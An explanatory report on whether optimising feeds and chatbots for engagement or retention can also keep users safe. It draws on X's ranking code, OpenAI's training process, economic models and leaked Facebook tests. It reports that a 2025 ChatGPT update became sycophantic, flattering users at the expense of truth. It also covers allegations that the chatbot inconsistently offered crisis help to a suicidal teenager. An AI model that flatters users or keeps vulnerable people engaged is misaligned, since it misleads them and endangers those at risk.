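# Whether one optimisation objective can serve both engagement and user safety

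## What engagement systems optimise and what user safety asks of them

Companies tune the machine-learning systems behind social media feeds and AI chatbots to maximise a measured quantity, called the objective. In consumer products, the objective is often a form of engagement, which is measured use of the product, such as clicks, replies, watch time or messages sent. Companies also track retention, the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. The same products have a user-safety goal, which is to avoid harming users and to recognise and help those at risk. If one objective can serve both purposes, a company that improves its product in the ordinary way also makes it safer, but if not, safety needs its own data, tests and decision-makers.

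Measures of engagement and safety can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, and his parents sued the company. According to their complaint, which Tech Policy Press quotes, he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March. In December OpenAI's moderation software had flagged two or three of his messages a week for self-harm, and by April it was flagging more than twenty. Judged by daily use alone, he would have looked like a devoted user even as the flags pointed to an emergency. OpenAI disputes the parents' account. It told the court that ChatGPT did not cause the death, that Raine had shown risk factors for years beforehand, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says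 ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Several families' suits against the company were still before a San Francisco court in late 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

The same problem arises, with less information, when a person scrolls a feed through the night, because the platform records the scrolling but usually not the reason for it.

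### How a feed ranks posts

Early recommender systems asked people what they liked. GroupLens, built in the mid-1990s for the discussion forum Usenet, let users rate posts with a single keystroke, and Netflix used star ratings. But few people would rate every post they read or film they watched, so designers turned to behaviour they could record without asking. This history comes from a text by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, reposted by Preamble. Most social media platforms now rank posts by predicted engagement, as El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues note in *BONSAI* (2026).

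X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its "For You" feed, which makes it a convenient example. When a user opens the feed, the system first gathers candidates. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. Others come from strangers, and a search model picks them because they resemble what the user has engaged with before. The system drops duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, then takes in the user's history of likes, replies and shares. For each remaining post it estimates the probability of a range of actions. X (2026) lists fifteen of them, including liking, replying, clicking, watching a video, lingering on the post, muting the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

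score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

X ranks posts by a weighted sum of predictions about how one viewer will respond, so the weights decide much of what a feed shows. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the weights in August 2026 as 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which traced the published code with the help of AI, gives −234 for reporting a post. It also explains that because the weights multiply predictions, one actual report does not cancel 468 likes, as a popular misreading has it. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and needs a large weight to affect the ranking.

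To illustrate the sum with invented probabilities, suppose the model gives a viewer a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 2% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. The photo scores 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.023, or about 0.13. For an insulting post about a politician, the same viewer has a 4% chance of liking, an 8% chance of replying and a 0.05% chance of reporting. That post scores 0.02 + 0.40 − 0.117, or about 0.30. The insulting post ranks higher in the feed, although the viewer is less than half as likely to like it and five times as likely to report it. Each predicted second of viewing also adds 0.004, so at face value a post with a predicted viewing time of half a minute gains 0.12, whether the person enjoys it or feels unable to stop watching.

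The code then adjusts the summed scores. For example, it lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author and multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. The system selects 50 posts from a few thousand candidates, checks them separately for things like spam and gore, and shows 35.

The user's behaviour on those 35 posts then becomes data for later predictions. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes a closed loop in which behaviour produces data, the data shape the algorithm, the algorithm determines what people see, and what they see affects their behaviour. Someone who lingers on bleak posts during a bad week can expect more of them, and each further hour of lingering counts as confirmation. Platforms also change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute observed of Twitter's earlier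 formula, and X still does. By December 2026 the weight for a like had risen to 0.708, and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown from 43.2 in August to 55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, who follows each release of the code.

### How a chatbot comes under similar pressure

A chatbot writes its answers rather than ranking other people's posts, so whatever its developers optimise affects the wording itself. They optimise both when they train the model and when they choose which version to release.

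OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT for both user approval and safety. Developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written rules of behaviour, and whether users like it. A signal often comes from a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict which answers people will approve of. It can also draw on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, as it did in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI withdrew that update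 within days because it had made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic, meaning prone to agree with and flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests.

OpenAI tests each candidate version on fixed sets of questions, has staff try it and runs safety evaluations. If the version passes, the company runs an A/B test, giving it to a small random group of users and comparing it with the old version on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Usage can influence a chatbot at this stage even if no reward signal includes it. If developers produce several versions that differ slightly in warmth, length or readiness to ask a follow-up question, and each time release the one people use most, after a few rounds the chatbot will have drifted towards whatever keeps people typing, without anyone training it to do so. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about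 a year, so release rounds are frequent.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Clicks and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings are proxies for what companies ultimately care about, or say they care about, such as whether a post was worth reading or a conversation left someone better off. Nobody can measure those things directly. Engagement is an attractive proxy because it is plentiful and easy to record, and because a product with no engagement has no users, whether it comes from a subscription service, a charity or a business that sells advertising. According to the text that Preamble reposted, even the BBC relies on engagement for recommendations.

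Engagement systems are weak where what people do differs from what they would endorse. El Malki and colleagues describe this as a difference between how people use social media in the moment and how they later wish they had used it. Lerman adds that ranking systems may favour in-the-moment behaviour because quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and more regular than considered judgments, and so easier to predict.

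An imperfect proxy can still be useful for describing the world, but it becomes a less reliable measure of what it stood for once people make it a target. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

Part of the effect is arithmetic. Suppose a measure M equals true value V plus an unrelated error E, and V and E follow bell curves of equal width. Among items with an unusually high M, only half of the excess over the average comes from V. The rest is error, because choosing the highest scores also favours errors that raise the score. In this mild case, the selected items are still better than average.

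Results get worse when somebody can raise E without raising V. If replies earn a post more reach, people who want reach will write posts that fish for replies, and replies become a weaker sign that anyone found the post worthwhile. X seems to have run into this. In November 2026 it added labels for posts that push people to reply, and it says it ignores predicted replies when ranking those posts. Mick, who found the change, could not confirm that it was live because one switch is missing from the public code. E can also rise without V when there are no spammers. A chatbot that learns from approval can learn to give answers that please without helping, and if the error term includes things like compulsion or loneliness, a system can raise engagement by making a user's situation worse.

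### Three safety tasks

"User safety" covers at least three different jobs, and a system can do one of them well while failing at another.

Not promoting harm concerns the material itself, meaning the posts a feed shows and what a chatbot says. X pursues this with a ranking formula that gives negative weights to predicted mutes, blocks and reports, and with a separate filter that removes posts for reasons such as spam or violence, whatever their score. The negative weights only reflect what a viewer is likely to object to, and a teenager drawn to posts about extreme dieting may never report one. The filter does not depend on her objecting, but it is looser for accounts she follows. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that following an author switches off 26 checks, because a false alarm would hide something the user had asked to see. That reasoning works less well for material that a vulnerable person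 seeks out than it does for spam.

Detecting a person at risk means judging their state over time, from evidence spread across many sessions. X's list of fifteen predicted actions includes no estimate of how the viewer is doing. Chat offers richer evidence. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems marked 377 of Raine's messages as self-harm content. According to the complaint, 181 of them scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. A company still has to decide how many flags, at what confidence and over how many days, mean that a person is in danger. Any screening for a rare condition will also raise false alarms about people who are fine.

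After flagging a user at risk, a system must also respond well, because a flag does not help the user if the conversation carries on as before. In the Raine case, the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not, according to Fortune's account of the allegations, while OpenAI says it directed Raine to help more than 100 times. These accounts could both be accurate, given how many messages pass in months of long daily sessions, but neither shows whether the responses were good. A good response might slow the conversation down, end it or send the user to another person, and each of those lowers measured use, at least for that evening.

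### Four places where an objective can sit

People who argue about what a product "optimises for" often have different parts of it in mind. An objective can sit at four levels.

The lowest-level objective is the training loss, the number that training minimises. For a model that predicts engagement, the loss falls as the predictions become more accurate. Correctly predicting that someone will ignore a post counts as much as correctly predicting that she will reply, so this training does not push engagement up. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, trains a chatbot to give answers that are rated more highly.

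A feed's push toward engagement comes from its ranking formula, which uses a model's predictions to order items. People choose the formula's weights and can change them without changing what the model predicts. In OpenAI's account, ChatGPT has no equivalent step, and the different signals are weighted during training.

The metric that decides launches, usually the result of an A/B test, also affects what a system optimises. A team can remove watch time from its formula and still optimise for it by releasing only changes that increase watch time.

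A company's top-level targets can include things that its ranking formula doesn't measure. In July 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a boost for posts between people who follow each other. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes his explanation that replies had come to feel "more like a battleground" full of strangers. Nothing in the ranking formula measures how hostile a thread feels. To make conversations friendlier, X increased the weight on an existing prediction, so that a predicted reply to an original post by a mutual follow now counts 20 instead of 5.

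ChatGPT has roughly a single objective in training, but not at release. In the process that OpenAI described in May 2025, training combined the reward signals, including safety, into a rating of each response and pushed that rating up. At launch, safety evaluations were separate from the A/B test and could block a version no matter how much users liked it. The company also stated more than one target. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, OpenAI played down time spent and clicks, said it paid attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and listed better detection of distress as a separate piece of work.

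## The argument that well-served users stay

OpenAI said it watches whether people return to ChatGPT because returning shows that they find the product useful enough to use again. "Our goals are aligned with yours," it told users, because people whom ChatGPT helps will want it to do more and may subscribe. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made much the same argument to a Los Angeles jury on 18 February 2026, in a suit brought by a 20-year-old woman known in court documents as Kaley or K.G.M. Her lawyers argued that Meta had designed Instagram to addict children. According to Allyn's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026), written for NPR, Zuckerberg called it a misconception that more attention is better for Meta's profits regardless of harm. If people feel they are having a bad experience, he asked, "why would they keep using the product?"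 He said a community where people don't feel safe is "not sustainable and eventually people go and join another community".

If he is right, a company needs no separate objective for safety. It can maximise retention, and protection will follow. The argument needs four premises:

1. People leave products that harm them.
2. They leave within the period that the company measures.
3. The measure connects their departure to whatever caused it.
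4. The people harmed are numerous enough to move the average.

The argument has some force. A feed that fills up with scams will lose users, and a company that tracks retention will notice the loss even if it has not defined "scam". Retention is also a better measure than clicks, since a misleading headline can get a click from someone who then stops using the site.

But the argument needs a stronger claim than that good products keep their users. Zuckerberg told the court that Instagram is valuable and that this is why "people will want to use it more", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). That may well be true, but people may also use a product heavily for other reasons. Kaley's lawyer showed the jury an internal Meta document from 2020 with the finding that 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep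 coming back to Facebook. If retention measured how well users were served, these children would have been among the best-served people on the site. Kaley alleges in her suit that she started on social media at six, became hooked, and suffered worsening depression and suicidal thoughts. Meta and Google denied that social media use directly causes such problems, but the jury found them liable in March.

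Average retention can rise even when harmed users leave, as Zuckerberg expects them to. If a change harms a thousand of a million users so badly that they all quit, retention falls by 0.1 percentage points. But if the same change persuades two thousand others to stay, retention rises overall and the company keeps the change.

### Why people stay with something they regret

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models how a person can keep using a product against her own judgement. The platform in the model wants its users to be happy but can only observe how long they stay, like a party host who sees an empty bowl of chips and refills it for a guest who was hoping to stop.

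The user sees a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and an impulsive self and a reflective self share control over her. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, she moves straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and it correctly foresees how the impulsive self will behave once she does. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants.

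Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as it is interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. The paper's word for this is "span".
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the paper calls "moreishness".

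A session starts with a stretch that the reflective self wants, with an average length of 1/(1 − q) items. Each of these gives her v and costs her W. Then comes a tail of p/(1 − p) items on average, during which she has had enough but keeps scrolling. These give her nothing and still cost her W each. So:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

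When the net benefit would be negative, she stays away and both numbers are zero. The table gives examples using invented values, with W set at 1.

| Feed | p | q | v | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Better items | 0 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 10 | 6 |
| More moreish items | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Still more moreish | 0.714 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
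| Slightly more again | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

When items get better, engagement and benefit rise together, as the retention argument predicts. Making items more moreish also lengthens sessions, but users get less out of those sessions. A company that sees only session lengths can't tell whether its items have become better or more moreish.

The user does eventually leave, so Zuckerberg's premise holds in this model, but it protects her very little. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can vary only moreishness, engagement peaks at exactly the point where the user's net benefit reaches zero. Up to that point, tests show engagement rising with moreishness, and just beyond it she quits "cold turkey". The risk that she will leave keeps the platform from making her worse off than she would be elsewhere, but not from eliminating all the benefit she gets from using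 it.

Moreishness isn't always bad for her, because things that are hard to put down are often enjoyable too. Suppose that, from the same starting point, any increase in p raises v by an equal amount. Her net benefit then rises to a peak of about 4.0, with sessions of 6.2 items. Engagement keeps growing until sessions reach 11.9 items, where her net benefit is back to zero. A platform that increased engagement only part of the way would leave her better off, but it couldn't tell from its engagement data when to stop.

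### When maximising engagement nearly works

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that engagement and benefit can conflict in only two ways. Either the most engaging content is more moreish than the most beneficial content, or it has a longer span and a lower value.

The case of longer span and lower value doesn't require an impulsive self. Raghavan (2022), in a plain-language summary of the paper, gives the example of someone looking for a tutorial video. One clear video would answer her question, but a series of confusing ones keeps her watching longer because she still hasn't learned what she came for. With W still at 1, a single video worth 4 gives her a net benefit of 3, while five videos worth 1.3 each give her 1.5, so engagement is five times as high for half the benefit. A chatbot that spread one answer over five replies would produce the same pattern.

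Engagement is a good guide under two conditions: no available content is very moreish, and all of it has roughly the same value. If p never exceeds a small number α, and v always lies within β of some typical value v₀, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

2β × (session length with the best content) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

If α = 0.05, β = 0.02 and v₀ = 1.5, and the best content gives sessions of ten items and a net benefit of 5, the loss is at most 0.40 + 0.08, or about a tenth of the benefit. The company can then safely maximise engagement. But if item values range from 1.25 to 1.75, β is 0.25 and the first term alone is 5, as much as the whole benefit, so the bound no longer guarantees any net benefit.

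The requirement of similar value is therefore hard to meet, even for content that nobody finds addictive. It looks especially hard for user safety, because a post about dieting that is harmless to one viewer can be dangerous to another.

### Causes, severity and small groups

Even when a harmed user leaves, the system has to learn from the departure, which engineers who build recommenders find hard. *PrefRec* (2022), a paper on training recommenders for long-term engagement, points out that when someone starts visiting more often, nobody can know exactly which recommendation led to the increase. The same is true when someone stops visiting. An A/B test avoids part of the problem, because random assignment ties a difference in retention to one version of the product as a whole, but it doesn't show why people left. The retention argument is therefore more plausible for decisions about what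 to launch than for training a model on individual posts or replies.

Retention also doesn't measure how badly things went. It falls by one user whether a person leaves a chatbot out of boredom or because its advice cost him his savings. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) considers an AI assistant that expects a dissatisfied user to disengage. Once the user leaves, nothing further counts for the assistant, though the user may suffer from a disastrous answer long afterwards. The paper compares this to limited liability, the legal rule that a company's owners can lose no more than they invested.

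The averages can mislead about benefits in the same way. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows two items at each visit. The user picks whichever she likes better, or neither. Popular items have a moderate value for everyone. Niche items mildly disappoint most people, but a small share of users love them. The platform can find out who those users are only by showing niche items and watching what people pick. Its engagement is the number of visits on which the user picks something, with later visits counting for less.

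Besbes and colleagues prove that if the share of niche-lovers is small enough, a platform that maximises engagement never shows a niche item. They compare this platform with one that offers one popular and one niche item until the user's choices suggest that she isn't a niche-lover. When each visit counts 1% less than the one before, offering both items lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises the total value to users by 53.4%.

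The gap is so large because engagement counts every pick equally, however much it means to the user. In the example, a user who sees two popular items picks one of them 84% of the time and gets an average value of 1.86 per visit. Suppose one user in a hundred loves niche items and, as the model's formula implies, values each at 99. Showing them to her raises her chance of picking something from 84% to nearly 100%. Averaged over all users, engagement rises by 0.16 percentage points, while her extra value of about 97 adds nearly 1 to the 1.86.

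A platform that gives more weight to future visits still has the same problem. When each visit counts only 0.1% less than the one before, the mixed policy lowers engagement by just 0.011% and raises value by 53.7%. Ignoring the minority still scores higher on engagement, but by a margin that most A/B tests would struggle to detect. This is encouraging for anyone who wants both goals, because it suggests that a platform can deliver large gains for users while losing very little engagement. However, the platform would need a criterion other than engagement to choose the mixed policy.

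The theorem assumes that niche-lovers are rare and that the platform knows how tastes are distributed. In simulations where the platform lacked that knowledge, Besbes and colleagues found a similar pattern when few people liked niche items. Users in the model always choose what is best for them, so they can lose only benefits they never discover. A model of harm needs users who sometimes choose against their own interests, as in the two-selves model.

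### What an incomplete measure leaves out

Some harms may have no effect on whether people return. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a system optimises a measure that omits some of the things people value. One of its examples is a recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. These four compete for limited attention and screen space. The model represents this limit by capping the sum of their squares at 100, and it defines total value as their sum.

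Suppose none of the four can fall below zero. The best outcome is then 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality will raise those two to about 7.1 each and reduce the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in general, if such a system settles, every omitted good ends up at its minimum, because as long as some of an omitted good remains, the system can trade it for more of the goods it maximises.

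They also prove the stronger result that the system can eventually drive total value below any given level. The proof assumes that people value more of every good and that every good uses up a shared resource. It also assumes that trade-offs turn bad when the system pushes them far enough, so that any extreme state of the world is either impossible or undesirable. At least one good omitted from the measure must be able to fall very low, and the optimiser must continue until it can raise its measure no further. The floor at zero kept the loss modest in the recommender example, but the floor for a user's safety is much lower, since people can die.

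A defender of retention could answer that it already accounts for safety, because users who are harmed leave. That is a fair answer for harms that do drive people away, so the theorems apply only to other harms, and only where safety and retention compete. Removing scams may improve both, but ending a late-night conversation with someone in distress lowers use.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The system could hold every good that the measure omits at its current level while it improves the others, or people could revise the measure regularly, as long as the system doesn't change things faster than they can react. When the system takes from an omitted good, it must also use what it frees rather than waste it. Both remedies require somebody to keep track of the omitted goods.

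### Whether a longer horizon repairs the argument

The natural reply is to measure over a longer period. A company could judge its product by how many people still use it after a month, and give less weight to clicks or minutes per session.

The two-selves model supports this reply. The impulsive self prolongs a session, but the reflective self decides whether to start one. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms look at how many people visit as well as how long they stay. As a feed becomes harder to stop using, users with better alternatives drop out while the rest stay longer. Long sessions and falling visitor numbers together are a warning that engagement no longer reflects benefit to users.

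A longer view can also address fatigue. In the model of *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), a user engages more often when recommendations are good enough and less often when they aren't, and she leaves if quality stays low. Her interest also declines as she consumes more. Suggesting a break can therefore increase engagement over a long enough period, but a system that maximises the current session would never suggest one.

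Companies find it hard to train on an outcome that is a month away. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), which concerns recommendations on Pinterest, defines the ideal objective as the user's retention and then replaces it with a proxy. One model predicts whether the user will open a recommended image, called a Pin, and another predicts what she will do from there. If she doesn't open it, the reward is zero, because she never enters what the paper calls the "rabbit hole". The system therefore works to increase something closer to the depth of a session than to retention, and the two-selves model gives reason to distrust that measure.

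Even if a company solved that problem and could optimise monthly retention directly, return visits would still be an imperfect record of what people want. Raghavan notes that they may reflect a mixture of impulsive and reflective preferences. For example, someone who comes across a video embedded in another site is already watching before she has considered whether she wants to, and a phone notification can work in a similar way.

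People may also misjudge what a visit will do to them, whereas users in the two-selves model know how strongly the feed will pull at them. In the last row of the table, p is 0.75 and a visit would leave the user 0.5 worse off. If she believes p is only 0.5, she expects a benefit of 1.5 and opens the app. She can make this mistake every day for a month, and the company will count her as retained.

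There is evidence that real users make such mistakes. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report a randomised experiment on social media and smartphone use. According to their later summary for Brookings, it took place in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults and covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants received temporary incentives to cut their use, and they kept using the apps less after the incentives ended, which suggests a habit. Others received a tool for limiting their future screen time. It reduced their use substantially, though people with perfect self-control would not have needed it. Participants also paid little attention to how habits form and were only partly aware of their problems with self-control.

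Allcott and colleagues use these results and an economic model of addiction to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The figure depends on the model, and it describes time that people would rather not have spent, which is milder than injury. It still counts against the premise that people leave, because these users wanted to use the product less but kept using it until someone gave them a way to cut down.

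Habit can make the retention argument fail even for a user who understands her situation perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit out, and they distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past use changes how a person feels with and without the product. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) applies a classic economic account of addiction to short videos. In this account, past viewing builds up a stock of "addiction capital", which strengthens the wish to watch more and makes a given amount of watching less satisfying.

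Adding habit to the earlier numbers shows its effect on retention. Suppose that restlessness now makes a day without the app worth −2 to a habitual user. She will open the app as long as a visit leaves her no worse off than that. Starting from the first row of the table, the platform can now raise moreishness until a session lasts 9.5 items, compared with 7.5 before the habit formed. At that point she loses 2 whether she visits or not. She would have been better off if she had never started, but returning each day is a sensible choice, so a longer measuring period will not reveal the loss.

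A lack of alternatives has a similar effect. Unhappy users can only "go and join another community", as Zuckerberg puts it, if there is one to join. In the two-selves model, W is the value of a person's alternatives, and the examples so far set it at 1. For someone whose evenings are lonely or dull, it might be 0.5. She will put up with a feed until its sessions reach 15 items, ten of them unwanted, because she has little better to do with the time. Users with better alternatives therefore leave before the more isolated ones.

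The model treats W as fixed, but a product can change it. A teenager who spends her evenings on a feed or with a chatbot may see less of her friends, and after some months they may stop calling. The user in the fourth row of the table gains nothing from her visits and is about to leave. If the value of her alternatives falls from 1 to 0.5, her net benefit from each visit jumps from 0 to 3.75, because benefit is measured against what else she could be doing. She is now much less likely to leave, even though the feed is no better and her life outside it has got worse.

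## What live feed experiments show

The two-selves model explains how a feed can hold people's attention while benefiting them less and less, but only measurements on real feeds can show whether this happens. Outside researchers often use browser extensions that record or rearrange the posts volunteers see. Platforms can test a ranking rule on millions of users, and much of what the public knows about those tests comes from leaked documents.

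### What engagement ranking selects

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm showed people with those they would have seen in chronological order. In February 2023 the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm picked for each of 806 American users and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants read both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Because the same people rated both sets, differences in their ratings come from the ranking and not from who uses Twitter.

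The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If the anger scores followed a bell curve, the algorithm's average tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. The algorithm's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 SD each. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's tweets than after reading the chronological ones.

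Users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly higher overall than the chronological ones (by 0.06 SD), but they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18 SD). Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so the feed that increased use also showed people political tweets they wanted less than those in the chronological feed.

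Before collecting any data, Milli and colleagues predicted that the algorithm's tweets would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. They reasoned, much as Zuckerberg did, that platforms test their algorithms on retention and that pleasant feelings bring people back. Readers were happier, by 0.12 SD, but they were also angrier (0.27), more anxious (0.12) and sadder (0.09). The prediction was the only one of the five main hypotheses that failed.

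An alternative is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten that the person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's selection. But almost all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two parties did not differ significantly from their feelings after seeing the algorithm's tweets. Milli and colleagues then tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side. This greatly reduced the hostile content and avoided the one-sidedness, but it relied on a second criterion chosen by the researchers rather than the users.

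Stated preferences would be an unreliable guide to safety for a similar reason, since someone with an eating disorder may sincerely say she wants more posts about fasting.

Nobody used the simulated feed in daily life, and the algorithm had already chosen about half of the tweets in it. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. El Malki and colleagues tried something closer to a live version with 15 users of the social network Bluesky, who described the feeds they wanted in plain language. They were able to filter out toxic and irrelevant posts, but setting up a feed took more effort than they were used to.

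Replies may partly explain why feeds promote posts that don't match users' values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American X users about their values in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts available to them. People mostly followed accounts that shared their values. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between a person's values and those in posts from followed accounts averaged 0.30, but the correlation with the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts was −0.15. Users' likes and reposts mostly matched their values, but their replies matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative.

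People often reply to argue, and X's formula weights predicted replies heavily whether they are friendly or hostile. This explanation is plausible but untested, as Epstein and colleagues acknowledge. Their engagement data came from only 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of it. A repeat of the study again found that the algorithm favoured values at odds with those of Democrats, but for Republicans the match was slightly positive.

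### Facebook's own tests

For *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) convened 18 experts from industry and academia for a day, then looked for public evidence to support what they said. One of their sources is a 2018 article in which Zuckerberg observed that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". This observation is in tension with his later testimony in Los Angeles.

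Also in 2018, Facebook reorganised its feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions", such as comments and conversations between friends. To measure the effect, it kept some users on the old ranking. The new feed increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those on the new feed and those who had gone six months without it.

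Comments and shares are still forms of engagement, however, and they turned out to be a poor guide to the quality of posts about politics and health. Cunningham and colleagues cite several leaked analyses in which the most engaging posts on these subjects were of low quality. In 2021 Facebook stopped promoting political posts on the basis of predicted comments and shares. The company could not have found this problem from average satisfaction, which had gone up.

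According to The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020), a Facebook researcher reported in 2016 that extremist content was thriving in more than a third of large German political groups. A small number of hyperactive users had an outsized influence on these groups, and Facebook realised that its algorithms were responsible for the groups' growth. Because such users produce so much engagement, a system that counts it gives them more say than everyone else.

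Facebook tested the conflict between engagement and user safety most directly in 2020, according to internal documents described in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020). The company asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world and found that they were more likely to rate widely seen posts as bad. Engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would rate as bad and moved those posts down the feed. Users saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often. An internal summary called the results "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried a weaker version, which demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This version left more of the objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

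The fall in sessions is a problem for the retention argument. In the two-selves model, opening the app is the considered choice, yet people opened it less often when Facebook showed them fewer posts of a kind that users considered harmful. Users may have been judging harm to the world, and people can enjoy a post that is bad for the world. Arguments and outrage may also bring people back even when they disapprove of them.

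Facebook disputed that usage had decided the matter. A spokesman, Joe Osborne, told the reporters that no change to the feed "is ever solely made because of its impact on time spent", and that their sources had no power to make such decisions. His statement does not rule out time spent as one reason among several.

In November 2020 Facebook also gave more weight to its quality scores for news publishers, because false claims about the US election were spreading. Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed". Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said the company had always intended the change to be temporary.

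### Short tests and long ones

Roose and colleagues give neither the size of the fall in sessions nor the length of the test, and the length matters because an early loss can turn into a gain. For example, Cunningham and colleagues describe a change in which YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or like tabloid journalism. After three weeks people were watching 0.5% less, but by three months they were watching more than a comparison group without the change.

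Facebook removed some of the quality measures from its ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

These two cases are good evidence for the retention argument, even though Cunningham and colleagues learned of them from leaked documents and books about the companies. They also show that the results depend heavily on how long the effects are measured. Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. After a test that short, YouTube would probably have kept its trashy videos, and Facebook would have dropped its quality measures.

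Most of this material, however, disappoints nearly everyone who clicks on it. In Facebook's test, the measures with the biggest effect targeted clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertising. Users get tired of this material and leave, as the retention argument predicts. A video about extreme dieting is different, because most viewers may find it harmless while the few it harms return for more.

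Platforms can also ask a small random sample of users a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" and train a model to predict everyone else's answers. When Facebook used such predictions to rank political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but other survey models did not, and their workshop report mentions no clear public evidence either way. The predictions are also rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 with people's real answers, so its model explains about 4% of the variation in those answers.

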